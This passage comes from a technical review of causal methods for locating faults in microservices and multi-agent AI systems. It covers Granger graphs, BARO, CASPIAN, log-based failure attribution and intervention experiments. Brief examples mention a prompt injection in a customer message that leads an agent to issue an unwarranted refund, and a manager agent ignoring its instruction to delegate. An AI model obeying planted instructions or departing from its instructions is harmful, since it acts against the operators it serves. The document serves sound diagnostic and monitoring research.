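They then injected five kinds of fault: heavy processor use, a memory leak, heavy disk activity, network delay and lost packets. They injected each kind five times into each of five services, for a total of 125 failures per application. Because the researchers caused each failure, they knew where it began. An arrow in a fitted VAR isn't supported by comparable evidence from an intervention.

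Each Granger-based method first drew a graph of the metrics and then used it to rank the services by how likely they were to be the source. The score is the average of five numbers: the share of failures in which the faulty service came first, the share in which it was in the top two, and so on up to the top five. With 12 services in random order, the expected score is 3/12, or 0.25. The table shows the lowest and highest scores across the five kinds of fault:

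| Application | Random choice | Granger graph with PageRank | Granger graph with random walk | BARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Boutique | 0.24–0.26 | 0.22–0.45 | 0.14–0.34 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Sock Shop | 0.33–0.38 | 0.38–0.81 | 0.36–0.49 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Train Ticket | 0.06–0.08 | 0.04–0.14 | 0.02–0.16 | 0.66–0.96 |

The Granger rankings mostly scored close to random choice. The clear exception was the score of 0.81 for memory leaks in Sock Shop. On an older set of Sock Shop failures, however, the same method scored 0.31 for memory leaks, against 0.33 for random choice, and on Train Ticket it scored 0.04 against 0.08.

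BARO compares each metric before and after the fault and ranks the metrics by how much they changed relative to their normal variation, without building a causal graph. It took about a hundredth of a second per failure on Train Ticket, while the Granger methods took more than three minutes.

### Why BARO works, and when it might not

A before-and-after comparison requires knowing when the fault began. The BARO scores in the table were computed using the exact time, which an operator may not have, so Pham and colleagues repeated the test with a start time 60 seconds late. BARO's scores on Train Ticket hardly changed and ranged from 0.72 to 0.99. The scores of NSigma, a similar method that uses the mean and standard deviation, had ranged from 0.61 to 0.96 and fell to between 0 and 0.12.

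BARO is more robust because it uses the median and the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values. Suppose one metric jumps by 30 standard deviations when the fault begins and another by 10. The normal record has ten minutes of one-second rows, but the late starting time adds one minute of faulty rows. Those rows inflate the standard deviation so much that the jumps shrink to 3.1 and 3.0 standard deviations, making it hard to tell which metric moved more. Measured from the median, the jumps are still about 20 and 6 interquartile ranges.

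The injected faults also suit this approach because most of them cause a large, sudden change in the metrics of the damaged service itself. A fault in the content of messages might not cause such a change. If the retriever returned irrelevant passages at normal speed, the largest change might be in the number of replies that the safety filter blocks, and BARO would then rank the safety filter first.

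BARO also has a narrower use than a map. It can identify the component that has probably just failed, but it cannot predict what would happen if an engineer replaced a healthy one. For finding the failed component, these tests support checking which metrics have moved furthest from normal before drawing any map.

### Why a poor ranking does not prove a poor map

The rankings on running software are weak evidence of whether individual edges are correct. Train Ticket has 4,032 ordered pairs of services, but each failure has only one label, the service that the researchers damaged. Pham and colleagues had no list of the true edges between the metrics of any running application, so they could not count how many of the inferred edges were correct.

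Some of their own results suggest that the ranking step can make the graph almost irrelevant. On the newer Sock Shop data, they combined a random walk with graphs from six different methods. Five of the six combinations, including those with Granger and PC, scored exactly the same on each of the five kinds of fault: 0.48, 0.46, 0.49, 0.45 and 0.36. Those five methods work in very different ways, so the scores can hardly measure which graph was better.

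A correct map could also give a poor ranking. In the basic forms that Pham and colleagues describe, PageRank scores a metric by the links that point to it, and a random walk scores it by how often the walk visits it. Neither score uses how much the metric changed during the failure. The router is upstream of nearly everything in the assistant, so a ranking that depends only on the shape of the map could put the router first even when the memory store had failed.

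The fault can also distort the map, because the data include rows from before and after it. Like the new release in the earlier example, a fault that shifts dozens of metrics at once would make a pairwise test produce many false arrows in both directions. An engineer who wants a map of normal influence should fit it to rows from before the fault.

### Neural Granger diagnosis

*Root Cause Analysis In Microservice Using Neural Granger Causal Discovery* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2024) proposes RUN, which replaces the VAR with neural networks. RUN trains one network to forecast each series. Every network receives the recent past of all the series, each multiplied by its own weight between 0 and 1. Training adjusts these weights along with the rest of the network, and a weight above 0.5 becomes an edge.

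RUN uses all the series together in each forecast, so it is closer to the conditional test than to the pairwise one. But it has no significance test, and its fixed cutoff does not limit the number of false edges.

RUN also removes every feedback loop by repeatedly deleting the edge whose two series have the lowest correlation. The assistant's model and its tool server influence each other, and RUN would have to delete one of these two real edges. Correlation is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which edge matters more.

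Lin and colleagues tested RUN on Sock Shop failures with 38 series and 600 rows. RUN placed the true cause among its top five candidates in 52 per cent of the processor faults and 36 per cent of the memory leaks, compared with 32 and 20 per cent for the best competing methods. These figures measure the ranking of candidates, and Lin and colleagues did not score the edges.

Pham and colleagues found a smaller advantage when they tested RUN themselves. It scored between 0.33 and 0.60 on Online Boutique, against about 0.25 for random choice, and between 0.33 and 0.48 on the newer Sock Shop data, against 0.33 to 0.38 for random choice. RUN took an average of 82 minutes per failure on that Sock Shop data and exceeded the two-hour limit on Train Ticket. A more flexible forecasting model has therefore not yet made Granger graphs practical for finding faults in large systems, and its effect on the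 accuracy of the edges is still unmeasured.

### Larger benchmarks and newer methods

The evidence on fault diagnosis has grown since 2024, but most of the new evidence concerns rankings. The benchmark *RCAEval* (2024) extends the data and software from the study by Pham and colleagues. Pham's doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026), describes the full benchmark, which contains 735 failures of 11 kinds in the same three applications. Each failure is labeled with the faulty service and with the metric or log message that points to the cause. For 360 of the failures, the data include log messages and traces as well as metrics. The thesis also reprints the 2024 results for Granger graphs.

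One of its newer comparisons includes MicroCause, which builds its graph with PCMCI and ranks the causes with a random walk that accounts for time order. PCMCI conditions on other series, so MicroCause is closer to a conditional Granger analysis than the pairwise graphs are. On 90 Train Ticket failures, MicroCause's average score from metrics was 0.20, which is better than random choice among 64 services but below BARO's 0.80 on the same metrics. The result is discouraging for finding faults with lagged graphs, but it has the same limits as the earlier rankings. PCMCI also did very poorly on synthetic data, so its settings may not have suited these metrics.

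Pham's own method, TORAI, combines the two approaches. It measures how severely each service departs from normal and groups services of similar severity. It draws causal graphs only within these groups, then combines the rankings. With metrics, logs and traces, TORAI scored 0.89 on Train Ticket. When it had to identify the right kind of evidence as well as the right service, it scored 0.68, compared with 0.54 for BARO. TORAI does not need a map of which service calls which, so it can also work when some services produce no traces. Its results suggest that a causal graph may be more useful after a simpler method has narrowed down the possible faulty services, but the scores alone do not show how much the graph contributes.

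Ninety of the benchmark's failures come from bugs in the code, such as missing function calls and incorrect return values. Of the failures in these data, a service that returns incorrect values most closely resembles a retriever that returns the wrong passages. But Pham identifies the cause of such bugs mainly from stack traces, which are log messages that show which line of code failed. A retriever that returns a plausible but irrelevant passage would produce no such message.

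Labels for where a fault started do not identify edges, so testing a Granger map would require a record of which services each fault reached, in what order and through which links. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, by Fang, Zhang and colleagues, takes fault propagation into account in its benchmark, a step towards such data.

### Starting from the known service map

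Engineers usually know much about which services call which, and some methods use this knowledge instead of inferring the whole network from metrics. CIRCA, for example, normally starts from a map of these calls. Pham and colleagues had no such map for their 2024 comparison and used the PC algorithm to infer a substitute, so CIRCA's scores there do not measure how well it performs with a real one.

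Mathews, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Fault Localization in a Cloud Stack Using End-to-End Application Service Topology*, measured the benefit of a map more directly. They modified RCD, which divides the metrics into small random groups and looks for the source of the fault within each. Their version, TA-RCD, uses the map to form the groups. It first groups metrics of the same layer and resource, such as the processor use of all containers, and then follows the paths from each service down to the physical machine.

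The map helps because it makes two related metrics more likely to share a group. Suppose each group has four metrics. If the method draws them at random from 200, the chance that the faulty metric shares a group with a particular neighbour is 3/199, or about 1.5 per cent. If the map narrows the choice to 20 metrics, the chance is 3/19, or about 16 per cent.

When Mathews and colleagues overloaded the processor of one Sock Shop service, RCD identified the correct metric in 7 of 100 runs and TA-RCD in 67. Both methods used the same metrics, so the map accounts for the difference. But these were repeated runs on the same data, so the figures mainly show that the map makes the result more consistent, not that TA-RCD would diagnose two thirds of all faults.

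The gain was much smaller on the wider benchmark, which covered three applications and six kinds of fault. On average, the share of failures in which TA-RCD ranked the right kind of metric in the top five was 0.06 higher than for the best competing method, an improvement of 18 per cent. These figures imply shares of about 0.39 and 0.33, so TA-RCD still missed the right metric in most failures.

A service map could help a sparse VAR in a similar way. If it left five possible sources for each of the assistant's series, including the series itself, each equation with a maximum lag of 4 would have 20 candidate coefficients instead of 80. That would give nearly ten usable rows per coefficient instead of 2.5, and leave 80 possible edges between different series to test instead of 380.

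The result would depend on whether the map was complete. Mathews and colleagues assume that one metric directly influences another only if the two belong to the same component or lie close together on the map. They use the map to guide the search and do not treat it as the true causal graph. Their map includes containers, virtual machines and physical machines, so it can represent two services that compete for a processor, which a map drawn only from traces cannot. An AI deployment may also have links that neither map records, such as a document that one component writes and another reads hours later.

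## What logs of AI agent systems have been made to show

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have applied a conditional Granger test based on the lasso or mBTS to the logs of an AI deployment. Eight differently worded searches, six of research preprints and two of the wider web, found none. Companies may have done it privately, but there are no public results from which to estimate such a test's accuracy.

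The searches found related work on multi-agent systems, in which several language models with different roles and tools work on a task together. One method, CASPIAN, scores the influence between agents with a form of transfer entropy. Others have a language model read the log and draw a graph of what led to what. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls its method "Granger-style", but the method blocks messages and reruns the system, so it is an experiment rather than an analysis of logs.

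### Links that traces already record

Many direct links in an agent system can be found without statistics, because the software records them. AG2 (2026), a framework for building multi-agent systems, records every agent turn, model call, tool run and choice of next speaker as a span, and joins the spans with a shared trace ID. The monitoring company Grafana draws a dependency graph from such records. Each node is one model call, and each edge comes from an identifier the agent sends for the previous call. If the assistant's model calls the tool server, the trace shows the link after one request, whereas a Granger test might need hundreds of rows to find it.

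A recorded link does not prove influence, since a passage that the retriever sends may have no effect on the model's output. *AGENTTRACE* (Wang, 2026) built graphs from three kinds of recorded link: consecutive actions by the same agent, messages between agents, and data that one action produces and another uses. Links of the first kind made up 61 per cent of the edges in these graphs, and they record little more than the order of events.

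Wang used the graphs to find the faulty step in 550 synthetic failures, each with 8 to 15 steps. The method ranked the right step first in 94.9 per cent of failures. It scored 87.3 per cent using only features of a step's position, such as how early it came and how far it was from the visible error, and 34.5 per cent using only features of the graph's structure. Position was informative partly because Wang placed 60 per cent of the faults in step 2 or 3. Wang argues that early planning errors also do the most damage in real systems, which is plausible but cannot be confirmed with this benchmark.

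Statistical inference is more useful for influences that traces miss. In the assistant, there could be at least four:

- **Shared memory.** One conversation stores a note and another reads it the next day. The two have different trace IDs, so nothing joins them unless the log identifies the note.
- **Caches.** One customer's question fills a cache, and the next customer's reply comes faster.
- **Common hardware.** The reranker and the model compete for the same processor without exchanging a message.
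- **User reactions.** A poor reply makes customers rephrase their question and send it again, so the model's quality affects the router's load.

Some of these influences take minutes or longer, so one-minute metrics have a chance of showing them.

### How CASPIAN scores influence

CASPIAN is the published method closest to a conditional Granger test on agent logs. Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026) designed it to detect when an error or a planted instruction is spreading from agent to agent. It examines four kinds of interaction, which they call channels: messages, memory, tool use and runtime behaviour.

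CASPIAN first converts the log into events, each with a source agent, a target agent and a channel. It then turns each event into a short list of numbers. For a message, the numbers come mainly from a text embedding, a numerical representation of its meaning. For runtime behaviour, they are quantities such as latency, token use and errors. CASPIAN averages the numbers for events that share a source, target and channel within a turn. It discards any event whose source cannot reach its target in the system's design.

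For each remaining source, target and channel, the score is

influence(source → target) = I(source now ; target now | target's history)

I stands for conditional mutual information, the information that the source's signal provides about the target's signal beyond what the target's history provides. The history is a moving average of the target's earlier signals in the same channel, with more weight on recent turns. In effect, CASPIAN predicts the target's signal from its history, then measures how strongly the source's signal is related to the part of the target's signal that the prediction missed. It estimates I from running covariances, which adds less than 1 per cent to the time each turn takes.

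For normally distributed signals with one number each, the score is half the logarithm of an error variance ratio, just as transfer entropy is half the Granger index. But there are three important differences from a conditional Granger test:

| | Conditional Granger test | CASPIAN |
|---|---|---|
| Source values used | Past rows | The current turn |
| Conditions on | The past of the target and all other series | The target's own history |
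| Decides on an edge by | A significance test | No test of single edges |

The direction of each arrow comes from the log, which records who sent what to whom. It can't come from time order, because the source and target values are from the same turn, or from mutual information, which is symmetric.

A more serious limitation is that the score does not condition on third agents. Venkatesh and colleagues expect the target's history to reduce false influence from shared prompts. This should work for a system prompt that stays the same throughout a run, but it does not work for a new user message that two agents read in the same turn. Suppose each agent's signal is the difficulty of that message plus independent noise, and the difficulty and both noise terms each have a variance of 1. The target's history contains nothing about the new message, so the score is 0.144 even if neither agent affects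 the other. This is half the false index of 0.288 in the earlier example of hidden request volume. Conditioning on the difficulty would reduce the score to zero.

Restricting the scores to feasible links removes some errors of this kind, and a service map could do the same for a sparse VAR. The restriction rules out most pairs in a pipeline, but none in a group chat where every agent reads every message.

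### What CASPIAN's results show about its edges

Venkatesh and colleagues tested CASPIAN on 2,908 runs, which came from 727 scenarios in each of four agent frameworks. They separated normal runs from runs with a spreading fault, using patterns in the whole matrix of influence scores. Across the two benchmarks, four frameworks and three groups of faults, the AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.96. (In a separate comparison with other detectors they give 0.915 for one framework, LLM Debate, although none of the six detailed results for that framework exceeds 0.894.)

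They also replaced the influence score with simpler and more complex ones. The last column is the share of faulty runs detected when 5 per cent of normal runs raise a false alarm:

| Influence score | AUROC | Faulty runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two signals | 0.748 | 53% |
| Mutual information without the target's history | 0.797 | 60% |
| Transfer entropy on the agents' full states | 0.908 | 75% |
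| CASPIAN's score | 0.906 | 79% |

Accounting for the target's own history clearly helps, as it does in a Granger test. None of the variants conditioned on third agents, so the benefit of that is unknown. The choice of data mattered about as much as the choice of score. The AUROC was 0.806 with messages alone and 0.883 with messages, memory and tool use. Runtime data such as latency accounted for the remaining improvement, which suggests that an operator should log both what agents write and how they run.

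A detector can work well even if its edges are wrong. If a fault makes many agents change together, the scores of false edges will rise along with those of true ones, and the alarm will still be correct.

The attribution results come closer to testing the map. CASPIAN correctly identified the agent where the fault began in 73 to 86 per cent of cases, the agent that did most to spread it in 69 to 81 per cent, and the agent that relayed it to other parts of the system in 65 to 73 per cent. It got all three right in 33 to 51 per cent of cases. Its three strongest paths overlapped with the reference paths by 0.63 to 0.73, measured as the shared part divided by the total.

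In these tests, only the starting point of each path rests on an intervention, because the benchmarks specify where the fault entered. Venkatesh and colleagues reconstructed the reference paths from message references, memory reads and writes, and the use of tool outputs. CASPIAN's scores come from the same logs, so some agreement between the scores and the paths is expected. Nobody removed a link to check whether the target would then behave differently. The researchers acknowledge this and define influence as "directed, history-conditioned predictive dependence", so CASPIAN's scores describe predictive edges at most.

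*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) measured information shared between agents across time steps. Groups in the control condition showed strong dependence over time but little coordinated alignment, so agents can be statistically dependent without working together in any useful sense.

### Graphs that a language model draws from a log

Most other research on agent logs is on failure attribution, which means identifying which agent and which step caused a failed run. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), divides the methods into data-driven, constraint-guided and causal-inference ones.

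*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIEF, which uses a language model to turn a log into a graph. The model divides the run into subtasks and summarises each agent's observations, reasoning, actions and results. It then links subtasks, agents and single steps, using references to earlier data where it finds them. To locate the failure, it works backwards through the graph and checks at each point whether the error arose there or came from upstream.

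The test data were 184 failed runs from a benchmark called Who&When. Its logs contain what agents wrote but omit the inputs they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that at least 21 per cent of these failures cannot be reliably attributed from outputs alone. They therefore built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs with full inputs, outputs, tool records and system descriptions. In the table, the methods know the correct answer to the task:

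| Logs | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 58 runs of a hand-built system | Single prompt | 50.0% | 5.2% |
| Same | CHIEF | 77.6% | 29.3% |
| Who&When, 126 runs of automatically built systems | Single prompt | 61.1% | 13.5% |
| Same | CHIEF | 76.8% | 52.0% |
| TraceElephant, full traces | Language model agent searching the trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, without inputs and system descriptions | Same | 54% | 17% |

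Operators often do not know the correct answer, and without it, accuracy on full traces fell to 59.1 per cent for the agent and 26.1 per cent for the step. Removing the components' inputs and the system descriptions had a larger effect, cutting step accuracy almost in half. Recording what each component received is therefore an easy way for operators to improve failure diagnosis.

In CHIEF, giving the language model the graph without the later reasoning steps raised step accuracy on the hand-built system from 5.2 to 19.0 per cent but lowered agent accuracy from 50.0 to 37.9 per cent. The developers also acknowledge that the model may invent edges, which would mislead the diagnosis.

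*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter rule. It adds an edge from an earlier step to a later one only if the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. This resembles the definition of direct influence, but a language model judges both conditions by reading the log, and no one reruns the system to check. DCFA improved step accuracy by up to 8.27 per cent over the best earlier methods.

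Even perfect failure attribution would not give a map of influence. As with the microservice faults, each run has only one label, which gives no information about most pairs of components. The label also depends on a view of responsibility. In TraceElephant, if one agent invents a fact and a verifier whose job is to catch such errors lets it pass, the failure is attributed to the verifier, even though the invented fact influenced everything downstream. Experts who independently labelled the runs agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

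### Pooling many short runs

A single agent run is usually too short to fit a VAR. Suppose an assistant's conversation has 20 turns, and each turn gives one row of values for 20 series. With a maximum lag of 3, there are only 17 usable rows to estimate 60 coefficients per equation.

But an operator may have many conversations. Fifty of them give 50 × 17 = 850 usable rows, or about 14 per coefficient. That is nearly three times the ratio in the 500-row simulation where mBTS found 96 per cent of the true edges. The analyst has to build the lagged rows separately for each conversation. Joining the conversations end to end would give 997 rows, but 147 of them would include lagged values from a different conversation.

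Pooling assumes the same influences in every run. If the retriever affects the model with a coefficient of 0.6 in half the runs and not at all in the other half, the pooled estimate will be about 0.3, which is wrong for every run. If the effect is positive for one type of request and equally negative for another, the pooled estimate may miss the edge.

Differences in average level between runs can create false edges even when the influences are the same in every run. Suppose a task's difficulty adds the same amount to the length of two agents' messages throughout a run. The difficulty and the noise in each message each have variance 1, and neither agent affects the other. Three past messages from one agent give only a rough idea of the difficulty, so adding three from the other agent improves the forecast of the first agent's next message. The error variance falls from 1.25 to 1.14, and the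 index is 0.09. With 850 rows the statistic is about 76, and the result is a strong false edge in both directions.

Subtracting each run's own average from its series removes this false edge but biases the coefficients, because each value in a short run makes up a noticeable share of the average. With runs of 20 turns, the estimate for a series that depends only on its previous value with a coefficient of 0.5 would be about 0.42. Longer runs reduce this bias, but adding more runs does not.

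Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) give the nearest published example of pooling in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, though they use process mining and causal discovery instead of a VAR. They ran a small calculator application 290 times with the same formula, combined the tool calls and their timestamps into one log, and mapped which calls depend on which. In most runs, the manager agent did the arithmetic itself, though its instructions were to delegate. In some runs, the calculator agent called a tool for evaluating parentheses, although the formula had none.

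These results suggest that pooling runs into one VAR is risky, because the runs took different routes even with identical input, and real conversations vary much more. Fournier and colleagues also calculate how many runs are needed to see a rare route. If 5 per cent of runs take a route, 59 runs are needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Fifty runs would contain two or three examples on average, or about 40 usable rows, so a VAR would probably miss an influence that exists only on that route.

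Hierarchical or panel VARs relax the assumption that runs are identical. *Bayesian inference of sparsity in stable vector autoregressive processes* (2026) cites them as the extension of sparse VARs to repeated recordings. In a hierarchical model, each run can have its own coefficients, but they are pulled towards a common average. With 17 rows per run, the individual estimates would depend heavily on that average. Fitting a separate model to each run and combining the p-values is possible with day-long logs but not with short conversations, where each model has more coefficients than rows.

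Significance tests also need care because the behaviour of each series changes during an agent run, which often begins with planning and ends with a summary. The randomisation test for mBTS cuts a source series and swaps the pieces, which would match planning turns with summary turns. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about this kind of failure in agents whose behaviour changes as they learn. For pooled runs, the analyst could instead exchange whole series between runs, pairing the router from one conversation with the model from another. This keeps turn 5 aligned with turn 5, but it also breaks the link through a shared task, so the analyst would still have to account for task difficulty.

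### Text, uneven turns and events

A VAR needs numbers at regular intervals, and agent logs consist largely of text. Text embeddings usually produce hundreds of numbers per message. With 300 numbers for each of the assistant's seven components and a maximum lag of 3, every equation would have 6,300 candidate predictors. An engineer would have to reduce each message to a few features, such as its length, its topic or whether it cites a retrieved passage. The test could then find only influence that shows up in those features.

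A language model could also replace the VAR. The test would compare how well the model predicts an agent's next message with and without another agent's earlier messages, given the first agent's own earlier messages in both cases. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) introduces a similar measure, called semantic transfer entropy, which detected differences between the two directions of influence in studies of persuasion and argument. A companion measure separates what several speakers contribute jointly from what each contributes alone, which could help with the problem of third agents that CASPIAN leaves open. As far as the published work shows, neither measure has yet been tried on the components of a deployed assistant.

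Turns are also difficult to use as time steps because one may last a second and the next two minutes. Counting turns suits influence that travels in messages, since an agent responds to the last message however long ago it arrived. But influence through a cache or a processor depends on clock time. An analyst who wants to find both may need two tables, one with a row per turn and one with a row per minute.

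In many systems only one agent acts at each step, so with five agents, a table with one row per step is four-fifths empty. Filling the gaps with each agent's last value is risky, given how much this harmed lasso Granger in the tests by Yi and colleagues. Using one row per full round of turns avoids most of the gaps but puts several actions in the same row, where a lagged test cannot detect their order. Ferdous and Gani list a neural method for irregular or incomplete series that fills in missing values while it estimates a Granger graph.

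Many of the important entries in an agent log are events, such as tool calls, refusals and retries. *Topology Identification and Inference over Graphs* (2025) describes autoregressive network models for such data. The past of all the series determines the probability of an event in the next row in a Bernoulli version, and the expected number of events in a Poisson version. An edge still corresponds to a nonzero coefficient, so the conditional Granger question stays the same. But the simulations of mBTS used continuous series, so their accuracy figures do not apply to events. Rare events are also as uninformative as rare error flags. A tool that the model calls in 2 per cent of turns would appear only about 17 times in the 850 pooled rows.

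## Experiments that change a component and watch the others

In the request-volume example, the retriever's load predicted the model's load only because the same requests drove both. An operator can rule out this explanation by setting the retriever's load at random, so that it no longer depends on request volume. If the model's load still follows the retriever's, the retriever must be influencing the model.

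Eichler and Didelez (2012), in *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models*, define a causal effect in time series as the average response of one series after someone sets another to a chosen or random value. They call the arrows in a Granger graph only "potentially causal".

### Randomising the retriever's load

The recorded data gave a coefficient of 0.5 from the retriever's load to the model's load one minute later. Suppose the operator now sets the retriever's load at random each minute for 100 minutes, keeping its usual variance of 2. The model's load also has a variance of 2, but none of it comes from the retriever, so the true coefficient is 0. The standard error of the estimate is √(2/(100 · 2)) = 0.1. In 95 per cent of such experiments, the estimate will fall between about −0.2 and 0.2, far enough from 0.5 to show that the edge is false.

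If the system instead had the hidden reranker, its log would look the same, but the experiment would give an estimate near 0.5, with a standard error of 0.09.

Customers keep sending requests, so an operator can rarely set a load directly. The operator can more easily send the retriever a random number of extra test queries each minute and compare the model's load with that number. If the extra load has a variance of 2, the standard error is again 0.1. Using the retriever's total load instead would give a false coefficient of 0.25, because part of the total still reflects request volume. The test queries must go straight to the retriever, since queries sent through the router would also reach the model.

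Some changes, such as a new search index, cannot be switched every minute. For these, operators can use a switchback experiment, which assigns the whole system to the old or new version for successive blocks of time. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) gives the example of a ride-hailing platform that tests two fares on 20,000 requests. If the platform draws the fare once per 1,000 requests, it has only 20 independent assignments. Similarly, a 100-minute experiment on the assistant has 20 assignments if each block lasts five minutes. If the model's load hardly varies within a block, the standard error rises to about 0.22, and a true coefficient of 0.5 would be barely detectable.

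Effects can also carry over from one block to the next, as when a backlog built up under the old index slows the first minutes of the new one. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) shows that the error of a simple comparison may then shrink no faster than the inverse cube root of the experiment's length, so halving the error would take an experiment at least eight times as long. Discarding the first observations after each switch helps considerably. Liu and Zhong's test of how long the carryover lasts gives only a lower bound.

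### Total and direct effects

Randomising one component measures its total effect, which includes everything that other components do in response. In the earlier chain from router to retriever to model, the router has a total effect on the model but no direct one. The direct effect matters to an operator who wants to know whether the router affects the model other than through the retriever.

Pearl (2013) explains in *Direct and Indirect Effects* that measuring the direct effect requires controlling the intermediate components as well as the source, for example by randomising both. If the operator set the router's and the retriever's backlogs at random, the model would respond only to the retriever's backlog.

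In a linear system, the direct effect of one component on another doesn't depend on the values of the intermediate components, but in a nonlinear system it can. For example, a larger set of passages might improve the model's replies when the context window is long but make no difference when it is short. By Pearl's definition, a direct effect exists if it appears at at least one setting of the other components, so an experiment at a single setting cannot rule it out.

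Another version of the direct effect holds each intermediate component at the value it would have had without the change. Pearl notes that measuring this in people would mean testing the same person with and without the treatment, which is rarely feasible. It is much easier in software, where an operator can run a request, save the reranker's output, change the retriever, and rerun the request with the saved output. If the reply then changes by more than the model's normal randomness, the retriever must have affected it through a path that bypasses the reranker.

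Two studies of language-model agents use similar controls. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) replaces the message between two agents that exchange internal numerical states, and keeps the receiver's context, weights, prompt template and decoding procedure fixed. *ValueFlow* (2026) measures how one agent responds when some of the five agents it reads express more extreme values, and separately analyses how such changes spread through a whole network.

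An operator can sometimes find a total effect without an experiment. Eichler and Didelez give an example that fits the assistant if the memory store influences the retriever and the retriever influences the model, each with a coefficient of 0.5. Hidden request volume affects the retriever after one minute and the model after two, with coefficients of 1, and all the random terms have the same variance. A VAR on the three recorded series then gives a coefficient of 1 from retriever to model, twice the true value, and a false direct coefficient of −0.25 from memory store to model. Its estimate of the memory store's total effect on the model two minutes later is still correct, at 0.5 · 1 − 0.25 = 0.25. The errors cancel because request volume affects the memory store only through the retriever, which an operator would have to know from the system's design.

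### Slowing down parts of working software

Brown, Kar and Keller (2000), in *An Active Approach to Characterizing Dynamic Dependencies for Problem Determination*, mapped dependencies in an online bookshop by deliberately slowing parts of it. The shop had ten database tables and 14 types of customer action, which made 140 possible dependencies. While 90 simulated customers used the shop, the researchers locked one table at a time for 25, 50, 75 and 99 per cent of each four-second cycle. They fitted a line to the average logarithm of the response time at each level. For a purchase request, the slope was 3.31 for the items table and 0.03 for the authors table, each with a margin of 0.26.

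The method found 41 of the 42 true dependencies and no false ones. It took ten two-hour runs and a half-hour baseline. Brown and colleagues could check every possible dependency against the source code, so this is much stronger evidence about individual edges than the microservice benchmarks provide. But the system was small and the simulated traffic was steady. The locks always increased in the same order, so with real customers a rise in traffic during the run could have looked like an effect of the locks. Randomising the order would prevent this.

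*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a platform that Netflix engineers use to run such experiments on real traffic. The platform makes calls to one service fail or slow down for a random 1 per cent of users and compares them with another random 1 per cent. Both groups use the system at the same time, so changes in request volume affect them equally. The comparison is less suitable when the groups share a cache or a queue, because a change for one group can then affect the other.

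### Blocking one message link at a time

*Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* uses a method it calls "Granger-style" to measure what each link between agents contributes to the final answer. For each question and each link, the researchers ran the system five times normally and five times with the message on that link blocked, keeping the agents, prompts and other links the same. The link's score depended mainly on how much accuracy fell when the link was blocked, and partly on how much more the final answers varied.

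The name is an analogy to the Granger test, which removes a series from a forecast. This method instead removes a message from the running system, so its result can support a causal claim that a forecast cannot.

The researchers trained a small neural network on 40 questions from each of six benchmarks to predict which links and agents to keep. They applied it to systems built with four design methods, removing 25 per cent of links and 20 per cent of agents. Token use fell by 20.1 to 25.6 per cent, and average accuracy rose by 0.44 to 1.09 percentage points. Accuracy fell in 7 of the 24 combinations of design method and benchmark.

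Most of the token savings came from removing agents. For one design method, removing a quarter of the links saved 1.7 per cent of tokens, and removing a fifth of the agents as well raised the saving to 25.1 per cent. The interventions were useful for choosing what to remove. Without the accuracy measurements, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 75.8 per cent on a general-knowledge benchmark and from 90.7 to 86.9 per cent on a coding benchmark.

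The interventions take many runs, which the reported savings exclude. A system with six links needs 60 runs per question, five with and five without each link, or 2,400 runs for 40 questions. Even so, the estimate for a single question is very rough. If the system answers correctly 80 per cent of the time and a link has no effect, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of 0.25. The method also sets negative contributions to zero, so a useless link would have an average measured contribution of about 0.1.

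Because the other agents respond to the missing message, the score reflects the link's total effect on the final answer. The score can also miss real influence. If two agents send the same fact to a third, blocking either message alone changes nothing, although blocking both might ruin the answer. The researchers did not test combinations of links because their number grows too quickly.

### Causal Agent Replay

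*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) intervenes on the steps of a single failed run. In one example, a customer's message contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. Causal Agent Replay restores the situation before one of these steps, has the same model choose again, and lets the run continue to a new outcome. It repeats this many times and compares the share of bad outcomes with the original run's outcome. It can also force an action, replace a tool's result, edit the conversation history or switch to another model.

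The repetitions are needed because a language model may respond differently each time. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Thought Branches* that a single sample of a model's reasoning is not enough to judge causal influence.

Shah's objection to this approach is that repeating a run from one step also repeats all the random choices after it. Suppose the decision to refund is wrong 30 per cent of the time and the order lookup has no effect on it. Repeating a failed run from the lookup reduces the share of bad outcomes from 100 to 30 per cent, but only because the agent makes the later decision again. Repeating it from the decision gives the same reduction, while repeating it from the refund call changes nothing. Shah's rule selects the latest step with a statistically significant effect, which here is the decision.

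This rule finds the last point at which a new choice could have prevented the failure, which may be well after the error began. For example, if the model writes a harmful reply and the safety filter would normally catch half of such replies, the rule will select the filter rather than the model.

When two steps cause a failure together, the method divides the responsibility using Shapley values, which average each step's contribution over every order of adding the steps. Shah tested this on a synthetic system that fails only if two steps both go wrong, which each does with probability 0.3 when repeated. Keeping both original wrong choices instead of repeating the steps raises the probability of failure from 0.09 to 1, a total effect of 0.91. Repeating either step while the other stays wrong lowers the probability by 0.7, so adding the two effects would give 1.4, more than the total. The exact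 Shapley values are 0.455 each. The method estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and about zero for an irrelevant third step.

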